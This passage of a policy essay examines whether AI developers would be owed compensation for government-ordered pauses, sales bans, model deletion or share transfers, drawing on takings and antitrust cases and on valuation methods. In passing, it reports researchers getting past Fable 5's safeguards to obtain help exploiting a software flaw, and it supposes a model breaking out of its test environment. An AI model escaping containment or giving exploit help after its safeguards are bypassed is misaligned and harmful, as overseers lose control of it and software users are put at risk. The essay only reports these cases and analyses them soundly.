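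Much also depends on what the judge compares the loss with. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a model worth $40 billion, and the government bans the model. The owners have lost all of the model's value but only 20% of the company's. Land cases generally look at the whole property, which points towards 20%, but no court has said whether each model would count separately. Musser notes that the two judges in the Philip Morris majority could not agree on whether the rule about total loss applies to anything besides land. In Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992), the Supreme Court remarked that anyone who owns goods for sale should know that new regulation might make them worthless, which gives developers little encouragement.

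### A temporary halt

Tahoe-Sierra (2002) concerned a planning agency that stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote new rules. The owners argued that they should be paid because they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Supreme Court held instead that a moratorium isn't automatically a taking and that courts should apply the Penn Central test. It added that a halt of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

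Part of the Court's reasoning was that land recovers its value when the ban ends, but a frontier model may not. If competitors catch up in six months, a six-month ban on selling a model could destroy most of what it would ever have earned. A developer would have a good argument on this point, but a stronger one against a ban on sales than against a pause in training, because after a pause it still has its methods and can start the next model late.

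A case about eggs better illustrates how courts might treat a temporary limit on a product. After salmonella outbreaks, federal rules stopped Rose Acre Farms from selling eggs from infected hen houses as fresh table eggs for about two years. A trial court awarded the company compensation, but in 2009 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most claims for money against the US government, overturned the award. The company had lost some profit but kept most of its business, and the rules protected public health. Inspectors had found salmonella in the hen houses, however, whereas an AI pause might apply to every developer before anyone had found a fault in a particular model.

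### Does danger remove the duty to pay?

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas when beer was legal there. The state then banned alcohol, which cut the building's value from $10,000 to at most $2,500. In Mugler v. Kansas (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing. It reasoned that banning a use lawmakers consider harmful to the public doesn't take property, because the owner keeps the building and may still use it for lawful purposes.

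In Lucas, the Court later narrowed this argument for land. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before South Carolina banned building on them. The Court said that a state which removes all of the land's value can't avoid payment just by calling the use harmful, and must show that older principles, such as nuisance law, already forbade it. One of the Court's examples suits AI fairly well. If a nuclear power station turned out to stand on an earthquake fault, the government could order its removal without paying, because the owner never had a right to endanger the neighbours.

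Whether frontier training resembles the power station again depends on the size of the risk. Judges usually want evidence that harm is likely before they stop something as a nuisance, and a general worry about superintelligence might not be enough. Evidence that a particular model had broken out of its test environment would help the government much more.

A separate exception covers emergencies. In December 1941 the US Army blew up oil terminals in Manila, hours before Japanese troops arrived. It paid the companies for the fuel and vehicles, but in United States v. Caltex (1952) the Supreme Court refused to make it pay for the terminals. A government that erased a model during a cyberattack might rely on this case to avoid paying, but it would have more trouble doing so if it had planned a halt months ahead.

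The closest precedent for stopping work on a lawful, expensive technology that is dangerous in the wrong hands is probably the case of a nuclear plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. Allied-General Nuclear Services spent more than $200 million there, with government encouragement, to recover plutonium from used reactor fuel. President Carter stopped commercial reprocessing in 1977 because he feared it would help nuclear weapons spread. The plant never opened, and the Federal Circuit refused the company compensation in 1988. However, the company had always needed a licence to operate and knew it might not get one. AI developers need no federal licence to train a model, so they have a slightly better argument that they were entitled to continue.

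### Four orders to one developer

Suppose Congress has authorised the government to act against a developer that has a frontier model on sale, some older models and a training run under way. If the government orders a six-month training pause, it very probably owes nothing. Under Tahoe-Sierra, a temporary halt isn't automatically a taking, and the developer can go on selling what it has. A court would still have to weigh the Penn Central factors, and would probably find for the government. The developer's chances improve if the government singles it out without evidence, or keeps renewing the pause beyond a year.

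The government probably also wouldn't have to compensate a developer for a permanent ban on selling its frontier model. In Andrus v. Allard (1979) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including objects that people had acquired legally before the ban. The owners could still keep and display the objects, and the Court didn't think they were owed the sale price. A developer could similarly keep the model and use it internally. If the ban covered internal use as well, or if the model was the company's only product, the outcome would be much harder to predict.

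Forced deletion is the most uncertain of the four. The government acquires nothing, so it is not quite a seizure like the one in Horne, but the developer loses the files completely. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that Virginia didn't have to pay for red cedars it had ordered cut down because they carried a disease of apple trees. A later federal rule gave owners of bump stocks, which make a rifle fire faster, 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. Courts rejected claims for payment, and the Federal Circuit reasoned in 2021 that a longstanding ban on machine guns already covered the devices. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that the ban didn't cover them. No equivalent law bans frontier models, so the government would have to rely more heavily on proof of danger.

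American companies have already had to delete models without being paid for them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition systems it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But the deletion was part of a settlement over alleged lawbreaking, so it doesn't show that the government could require the same of a developer that had obeyed the law.

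Owners have their strongest claim to compensation when the government forces them to transfer shares, because shares are plainly property and someone else ends up holding them. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or shareholders may challenge Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825, on constitutional grounds. The government might answer that the transfer is a tax, and taxes aren't takings. Nobody knows whether a court would accept a one-off tax payable in half a company's shares.

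Winning the argument would not guarantee any money, though. In 2008 the US government lent the failing insurer AIG $85 billion and took almost 80% of its equity. A judge ruled in 2015 that taking the equity had been illegal but awarded the shareholders nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would have been worthless. An appeals court later threw out the claim because it belonged to AIG rather than to its shareholders. If the government took over OpenAI and Anthropic after investors had rejected them, as Schneier and Sanders propose, its lawyers would probably argue that those companies' shares would also have been worthless without government help.

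Congress could remove some of this uncertainty by writing a claims procedure into the law. The pesticide statute in Monsanto sent disputes about value to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court accepted that arrangement. The Massachusetts tobacco law had no procedure for paying compensation, and it was struck down entirely. Musser suggests that AI laws should copy the pesticide model. A court would then be more likely to decide how much compensation is owed than to strike down the law, which is probably the better outcome for a government that needs a fast halt.

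### Statutes that promised payment

Congress has sometimes promised compensation for restricted technology without a court ordering it to. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissionable material and revoked patents that were useful only for making such material or for atomic weapons. The Act required just compensation for both, and a special board set the amounts for patents.

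The best-known claim came from Enrico Fermi and his former colleagues in Rome, who had a 1940 American patent on slowing down neutrons to make them more effective. The wartime plutonium programme used this process. In 1953, 13 years after the date of the patent, the government paid $300,000, a modest sum for a process so important to the bomb.

Nuclear patents, like frontier AI, have few holders and both civilian and military uses. But a patent owner's claims are set out in a public document. A government buying a dangerous AI capability would first have to find out what the developer knew, and the developer would have good reasons not to write it all down.

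The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is closer to paying for restraint, because the inventor keeps the invention but may not publish or patent it. If a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office can impose a secrecy order and renew it each year. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time. An inventor can claim for damage from the order and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

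Inventors have had little success with claims for the damage alone. They have to prove an actual loss, and it is hard to show what an invention would have earned when nobody was allowed to hear about it. In Constant v. United States, an inventor lost in 1982 because the court considered his losses too speculative. Developers would have an easier time with a model already on sale, since they could point to its revenue. If the government stopped a model before release, they would be in much the same position as the inventor.

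Secrecy can also end a lawsuit before a court considers compensation. In August 2026, the US government ended a patent and copyright infringement suit over identification software by invoking the state secrets privilege (Lidgett 2026, *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*). There is no sign that the suit involved a secrecy order, but a developer whose claim depended on classified test results could face the same obstacle.

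The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property in return for just compensation, but that power lapsed in 1953. The Act now mostly lets the government require companies to fill federal orders first. The government pays for what it buys, but it doesn't compensate customers whose orders are delayed. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late because the manufacturer had put military work first during the Vietnam War. A jury awarded the airline more than $20 million, but an appeals court overturned the award in 1976, partly because the Act protects companies that delay other orders to comply with it. The Act is not well suited to paying for a pause, because it was designed to get companies to produce things.

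### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest real case is a temporary halt to sales. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

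The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could do the same, and added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and customers got Fable 5 back a day after they ended.

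The legal basis was questionable. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter's restrictions covered all foreign nationals. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

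A more basic problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export, because customers get only its answers, not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that it doesn't count potential access alone as a release of technology. The government could respond that customers with enough of the answers can train a copycat model on them. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules also exempt finished software that a determined buyer could take apart.

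Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, took a view more favorable to the government. Writing before the letter became public, he found its authority at least plausible, partly because export rules can cover information that helps people build controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't do so.

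There is no sign that Anthropic asked for money. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the order but said the company would comply. By the end of the month, Anthropic had itself promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

The one known lawsuit came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, lost access to a model that its Canadian programmers relied on, and called the harm existential. It asked a court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that Commerce had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the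 case within days of the order ending, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). No judge therefore ruled on the government's authority.

Legion would have struggled to win compensation. During the First World War, the US government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, including steel that the Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy cheaply. Omnia lost a large profit, but the Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed it nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. Any scheme that halts a model would leave many businesses in Omnia's position unless it provided for paying them too.

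Anthropic's own claim would have been slightly stronger, but still weak. It lost about two and a half weeks of sales from two models and kept its others. Doubts about whether the order was lawful would not necessarily have ruled out payment. In 2024 the Federal Circuit allowed landlords to seek compensation for the federal pandemic eviction ban, even though the agency that issued it had probably exceeded its powers. Such claims must be filed within six years, so Anthropic could in theory sue until June 2032. It may reasonably have preferred to get the models back quickly, especially as it was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate blacklisting.

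The episode is less informative about a pause in training, because the order left Anthropic free to train new models. The ban on foreign employees would still have hurt its research if the ban had lasted.

### What Germany paid for

Germany's exit from nuclear power shows what can happen when a government breaks a promise. A 2002 law phased out the industry by giving each reactor a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce. In late 2010 Parliament increased those amounts, which would have kept reactors running about 12 more years on average. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it cancelled the increase and set final closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

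The Constitutional Court ruled in December 2016 that the closures were mostly lawful. They did not count as expropriation, because the state had not acquired the reactors. But the court required compensation for electricity from the 2002 allowance that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce before the closing dates, and for money that companies had spent on their plants in the few months when the 2010 extension seemed secure. The companies had no right to compensation for the extra electricity promised in 2010.

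The government took over four more years to settle. In 2020 the court rejected its first attempt at a compensation law, and in March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The deal valued the unused electricity at about €33 per megawatt-hour. As part of the settlement, Vattenfall, a Swedish company, also dropped a claim for more than €4 billion under an investment treaty.

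Like frontier AI, the reactors were legal, costly and, to their opponents, dangerous enough to shut down. But the German payment depended on a promise that the reactors could generate a set amount of electricity, and AI developers have no such promise. A government that issued compute permits, as in Plan A, might create one. If it gave a developer the right to use a certain amount of compute for five years and cancelled that right after two, the developer would have a basis for claiming compensation. American courts might be less willing than the German court to award it, since the Federal Circuit has refused to compensate gun importers whose permits the government cancelled. A careful permit law would state from the start whether the government must pay when it cancels a permit.

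Right after Fukushima, the German authorities closed the oldest reactors for three months. E.ON later claimed roughly €380 million for that halt, but it also lost in 2016 because it had not challenged the order at the time. A developer that wants compensation for a pause may likewise have to challenge the government during the pause, which would give developers an unwelcome incentive to fight it.

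### When a rival pays

A developer's competitors may gain more from its pause than anyone else, but their payments are also the most legally suspect. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and paying a rival not to compete is close to the standard example. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year while it has a market to itself, but would earn $30 million if a rival entered, as would the rival. The company can pay the rival $40 million to stay out and keep $60 million, so both make more than they would by competing. Their customers get higher prices or worse products.

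FTC v. Actavis (2013) was about a deal of this kind. Solvay sold AndroGel, a testosterone treatment, and filed patent infringement suits against Actavis and other companies that wanted to sell cheaper copies. In a settlement, Actavis agreed to stay off the market until 2015, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for other services. The Supreme Court held that a large, unexplained payment from a patent holder to a challenger can break antitrust law even if the patent would lawfully have kept the challenger out. Such payments are not automatically illegal, so judges have to examine the effects of each deal.

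Developers that paid a rival to stop training would have a weaker defense than Solvay, because they have no patent that might have kept the rival out anyway. Their deal would look more like one between two bar-exam course providers. One agreed to leave Georgia in return for a share of the other's revenue there, and the price of the course rose from $150 to over $400. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the agreement was unlawful on its face.

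Developers would argue that their agreement was meant to protect the public. A society of engineers once used this defence for its ban on competitive bidding, arguing that low bids lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected it in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and private groups could not overrule that decision. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to hold back technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers' deal made the public less safe, while an AI slowdown is supposed to do the opposite. A court might care about that difference, but it would be risky for developers to count on it.

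### The September 2026 lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged slowdown agreement that involved no payment. They filed in federal court in Northern California on 18 September 2026 and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their main evidence is that Anthropic's Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of the other three AI businesses publicly agreed the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

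The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", an agreement that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. On this view, the pauses of 2026 were lawful if each company really decided alone.

There seems to be little evidence of an agreement. Antitrust plaintiffs need facts that point to one, and competitors can do the same thing or praise the same idea without agreeing to anything. The suit also relies on the July statement "Pacing the Frontier", but employees signed that statement, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. They asked the US government for help, and antitrust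 law generally protects companies that lobby together. Google's reported releases that autumn are also hard to reconcile with an agreement to slow down.

Altman's reply to the essay may be more useful to the plaintiffs. Amodei had suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman wrote that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before beginning the work. He could have meant work inside his own company, but a plaintiff's lawyer would read it as work with other companies.

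The court does not appear to have ruled yet, or to have decided whether the four plaintiffs can represent other subscribers. The plaintiffs would also have to quantify their loss, which is hard when nobody knows what the missing improvements would have been. The award could still be large, because successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their damages. If 10 million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for six months, the damages would be $120 million and the award $360 million.

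A payment between developers would make a similar case much easier to prove, because it would leave a contract and a bank transfer, which are harder to explain away than a friendly post on social media. Companies outside the deal would also have reason to complain. The Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its own model is about six months behind the leaders. The institute's David Bellamy told WKAR, in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that a freeze would hand the market to whoever had the strongest model that day. Payments among the leaders would add to that advantage if smaller companies had to stop without getting a share.

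### How a payment could be lawful

The antitrust waiver Amodei proposed would not be enough to protect a payment. It was meant to cover conversations, and the Trump administration rejected the idea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Even a friendlier Justice Department could only promise not to sue, and subscribers could still do so.

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, and it has already created a limited one in the Defense Production Act. Companies that join a voluntary agreement under government supervision can cite the agreement as a defence against antitrust claims. The agreement must serve national defence, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Medical suppliers used such an agreement to coordinate during the pandemic. No one has tested the defence for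 a deal to hold back production, so developers would be taking a risk if they relied on it to pay each other.

It would be safer for the government to collect any levy by law and sign a separate contract with each developer. The developers would then have no agreement with each other, because each would only be accepting or refusing the government's offer. The legal problem would return if they met beforehand to decide how much to ask for.

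## What market value means for a model, a capability and a company

Anyone who pays a developer to stop must decide how much to pay, whether or not the law requires the payment. The usual starting point is market value, the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if neither were forced to trade. Appraisers' three standard methods of estimating it work fairly well for a data center, badly for a model, and hardly at all for a single capability.

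### Three ways to appraise something

The replacement cost method asks what an equivalent would cost to build today, then takes something off for age:

value = cost of an equivalent today × (1 − share of its usefulness already gone)

The income method adds up the cash that the owner can expect each year after costs, and counts later cash for less:

value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

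Here C₁ is the cash in the first year, C₂ the cash in the second, and so on. The discount rate r is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and taking a risk. If r is 10%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 today, compared with about $25 if r is 15%.

The comparable sales method starts from the price of something similar and scales it:

value = price of the similar thing × (size of this one ÷ size of the similar one)

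Size could mean floor area for a house or yearly revenue for a company. The method is popular for houses because similar houses often sell nearby.

### Model weights

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips for 100 days, or 120 million chip-hours. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts the rent of one recent Nvidia chip at about $4 an hour on a six-year contract and $6.75 on contracts of a year or less. Renting the chips to repeat the run would therefore cost about $480 million at the lower rate or $810 million at the higher one. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to that.

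The income method gives a very different answer. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of revenue in a recent quarter. If that share held in the third quarter, a handful of new models earned over $13 billion. Much of that paid for the chips that run them, but the rest was probably still several times the cost of a training run.

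Most of the gap is the value of having the model now, before competitors have one as good. So if a government orders a developer to delete its weights but lets it retrain, a fair estimate of the loss is the cost of the new training run plus the profit lost until the new model is ready. If the government also forbids retraining, the replacement cost is irrelevant.

Comparable sales can't be used to value a frontier model, because developers don't sell the weights outright. They sell access or give the weights away, and weights given away have a market price of zero. A developer that did sell its weights could also keep a copy. The price of one extra copy is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would want for deleting every copy, and there is no market for such deletions.

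### Why a capability has no price of its own

Pricing is even harder when the payment covers only one capability, such as advanced cyber skill. A training run produces many capabilities, and they share most of its cost. Suppose a model good only at coding would cost $900 million to train, one good only at hacking would cost $800 million, and one good at both would cost $1 billion. The hacking skill then costs $800 million on its own but $100 million as an addition to coding. An accountant could defend either figure or anything in between.

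An appraiser using the income method would compare the model's sales with and without the capability. This is at least possible for OpenAI's Astra, because OpenAI sells it with the most advanced cyber work blocked for most customers. But finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. A block strict enough to stop attackers will therefore frustrate programmers too, and some of the lost sales will look like lost coding sales. Only a small group of approved users has the unblocked version, so its revenue doesn't show what customers would pay in an open market.

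The nearest comparable sales are of individual software flaws. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought such flaws, offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner tapping anything. A model that could find a thousand of these should be valued at less than $2.5 billion, because that many new flaws would push down the price. Many of the keenest buyers would also be criminals or hostile governments, and nobody should have to compensate a developer for sales it couldn't lawfully make.

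A capability also loses its value quickly. Yeni Şafak's article cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that freely downloadable models trail closed models by about four months. It adds that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. A payer who buys out a unique capability may therefore find that anyone can download an equivalent a few months later.

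Prices show a similar pattern. Yeni Şafak, citing data from the investment research firm Morningstar, reports that the price of processing text with AI fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. If the fall was steady, it was roughly 15% a month. Some of it may reflect customers switching to cheaper models, so it doesn't cleanly measure the change in price of a single capability. Epoch AI measured that more directly in 2025 by holding the test score fixed. It found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen about 40-fold a year, and that the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold across tests.

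But customers will still pay a lot for the best model. On Vercel, a platform that gives programmers access to many models, open models handled over half the text traffic in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. The owner of a leading model can therefore honestly ask for billions, though the same model might be worth very little a year later, when it may no longer be the best.

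### A chip cluster

Chips are much easier to value, since they are physical goods that many people want and the owner can't keep a copy. A cluster of 100,000 of the Nvidia chips above, rented out every hour for a year, would bring in $3.5 billion at the six-year price and $5.9 billion at the short-term price. Nvidia also guarantees some cloud companies a minimum rent. In one example from the low end of those guarantees, the minimum averages $2.36 per chip per hour, or about $2.1 billion a year for the cluster.

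Even here, the yearly income varies almost threefold with the type of contract. Rental deals are private, and Nishball and colleagues write that there is no good reference for what used chips will be worth. Their firm sells price data to lenders, which gives them an interest in saying so, but the lenders seem to agree. They typically lend only 70% to 80% of a cluster's value, and they want a guarantee from a strong company first.

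Specialised chips are harder to price. Anthropic will lease equipment from a new company that buys it from Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, Broadcom has agreed to cover the difference if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount. A credit analyst quoted in the article thinks Google's chips would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them. A payer that took over such a cluster would probably find few comparable deals to base a price on.

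### What Anthropic and OpenAI are worth

Anthropic should be the easiest company to value because it has a share price. It went public in November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and other rights to shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

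Press reports of Anthropic's value differ, presumably because they count different shares. A News put it at about $2 trillion on the first day of trading, when the shares reached $111.50. Two weeks later, in December, the shares hit $122.18, but CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put the company's value at only $1.63 trillion. On what appears to be A News's wider count, that price implies about $2.2 trillion. A contract that promised Anthropic's owners "market value" without specifying which shares to count would leave close to $600 billion in dispute.

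The date matters just as much, because the shares rose 65% in eight days, from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to their price on 3 December. A share price is also what people pay for a small stake. Anthropic sold about 5.8% of its equity in the offering, and owners who chose not to sell may well want a higher price. Nobody can buy control on the stock market, because the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, as the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

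Replacement cost gives a very low value for Anthropic as a whole. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. On that basis, building Anthropic had used up less than $10 billion of outside money, which would not be enough for any rival to copy it.

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. By the end of October, revenue was running at $81 billion a year. The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that investors can turn into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules treat this as a loss. According to thezvi, the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in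 the first half of the year. An appraiser who relied on the headline loss would therefore undervalue the company.

Commitments to buy computing power matter more for a pause than anything else in the accounts. In late September, a Reuters article carried by CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, described a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. In the draft, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over about a decade, and about 80% of this was either non-cancellable or payable whether or not the company used the chips. The binding commitments were $161.2 billion for Broadcom equipment, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. A further $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI was largely cancellable at 90 days' notice.

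By November the total had grown to $895.4 billion, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. More than $450 billion falls due by 2030 and roughly as much again by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The new total may not be 80% binding, as the earlier one was. The published totals count different things, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, and Yeni Şafak puts the payments that Anthropic can't escape at $417 billion, less than half of the new total.

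OpenAI is not publicly traded, so its figures are less complete. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, when its revenue was about $2 billion a month, and by October it was negotiating a new round at about $1.4 trillion, according to Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*. These valuations probably overstate what all the shares are worth, because investors in such rounds often get protections that other shareholders lack. Stargate, OpenAI's best-known building plan, should cost $500 billion, which OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

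OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious companies to compare when valuing either one. In their spring funding rounds, investors valued OpenAI at 35.5 times its yearly revenue and Anthropic at most at 20.5 times. At OpenAI's multiple, Anthropic's revenue at the time, $47 billion a year, would have implied a value of $1.67 trillion, compared with the $965 billion at which investors had just valued it.

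### What income would justify these prices?

Peterson, an economist at the University of Poitiers, runs the income method backwards. He takes the spring valuations as given and calculates how much revenue each company would need in ten years to justify them. In his main case, he assumes that investors want a return of 15% a year. The companies lose 10 cents of cash per dollar of revenue at the start, improve steadily, and keep 25 cents per dollar by year ten. After that, they grow by 2% a year forever.

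OpenAI would then need $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten and Anthropic $1.47 trillion, or $2.79 trillion together. On more generous assumptions, a 10% discount rate and a final margin of 40%, the combined figure drops to $733 billion. The $2 trillion a year in *After the AI Crash* was for the whole industry, and the paper also cites a J.P. Morgan estimate of $650 billion. At the higher valuations that people were discussing in October, $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, the two companies would together need $5.37 trillion on the strict assumptions and $1.41 trillion on the generous ones.

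The generous assumptions are demanding but conceivable, and Peterson doesn't claim that investors are wrong. He also points out that the companies might earn money in other ways, such as from a share in new drugs. The more important result for compensation is that the valuation depends heavily on assumptions nobody can check. About three quarters of the value in his main case comes from cash earned after year ten, when today's models will be long obsolete.

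Both sides in a compensation dispute would hire experts, who would argue over two percentages in the valuation. If Anthropic's revenue grows to $386 billion in ten years, those percentages could change the company's value by almost $700 billion, from $965 billion under the generous assumptions in Peterson's formula to roughly $270 billion under the strict ones.

Other analysts find the valuation similarly fragile. The financial data company PitchBook (2026) calculates that Anthropic's fair value falls by 70% to 81% if its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, drops below 35%. PitchBook estimates that the margin was about 44% in the second quarter. An auction, in which developers name their price for stopping, would avoid some of this guesswork.

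### What a court would count

Two American cases from the 1940s address how much the government owes when it has to pay. In 1942 the US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, to wash soldiers' clothes, and kept it until 1946. The company had nowhere else to do its washing, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury set the rent at $70,000 a year but awarded nothing for the customers the company had lost.

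In Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States (1949), the Supreme Court held that the company could also claim compensation for the customers it lost. When the government takes a shop permanently, it normally pays only for the premises, because the owner can move the business elsewhere. An owner who will get the premises back in a few years can't sensibly move. The government therefore owed the company a market rent plus any loss in the value of its customer relationships.

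If the government took over a frontier developer for a year and ran its models, under the same approach it would owe the owners rent for the weights and data centres, plus the fall in the value of the business. Suppose the rent is $30 billion, and the business with customers is worth $100 billion before the takeover and $60 billion after it. The government would owe $70 billion. For an AI company, most of the fall would probably come from losing its lead over rivals, which would happen much faster than a laundry would lose its customers.

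The case is less useful to a developer that has only been ordered to pause, because the Army occupied the laundry and used it. A payer could still use the formula in a voluntary contract. The Court also refused to count value that only the owner sees in a property. Anthropic may sincerely believe that the world is safer if it builds the technology, but no willing buyer would pay for that belief, so it would not count toward the price.

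United States v. Miller (1943) concerned land in California that the government needed for railway tracks, because a new dam was going to flood the old line. News of the dam had driven up the price of the land. The Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to pay for an increase caused by its own project if the land had probably been within the project's scope from the time the government committed to it.

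The Miller rule could save a payer a great deal of money. A government might halt three of four frontier developers and then turn to the last one, whose value has tripled because it has no competition left. Under the rule, the government would owe that developer its value from before the halts, as long as the plan probably covered all four from the start. But the rule only helps a payer that can force the sale. In a voluntary buyback of chips, an owner can refuse the old price if prices have risen.

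The rule also applies to falls in value. In a 1961 case about a power company's land rights, the Court said that appraisers must ignore a fall caused by the prospect of the taking itself. Otherwise a government could threaten to seize a company, wait for its share price to collapse, and buy it cheaply.

### Is a price that already expects regulation fair?

Investors in Anthropic knew that governments might restrict it. Its prospectus had 93 pages on risks, including the risk that an AI accident at any company could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Some investors worried about a crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). If these worries lowered the share price, a payer who bases the payment on that price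 will pay less than the company would be worth without regulation.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is worth $200 billion if nobody restricts it and $80 billion if the government halts its research without paying. Investors think a halt has a 25% chance, so they value the company at 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 80 = $170 billion. If the government then halts the research, the owners lose $120 billion measured against the unregulated value, or $90 billion measured against the market price.

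The smaller figure seems fairer to me. Anyone who bought at the $170 billion valuation already got a $30 billion discount for the risk of a halt, and paying the full $120 billion would give them that $30 billion again.

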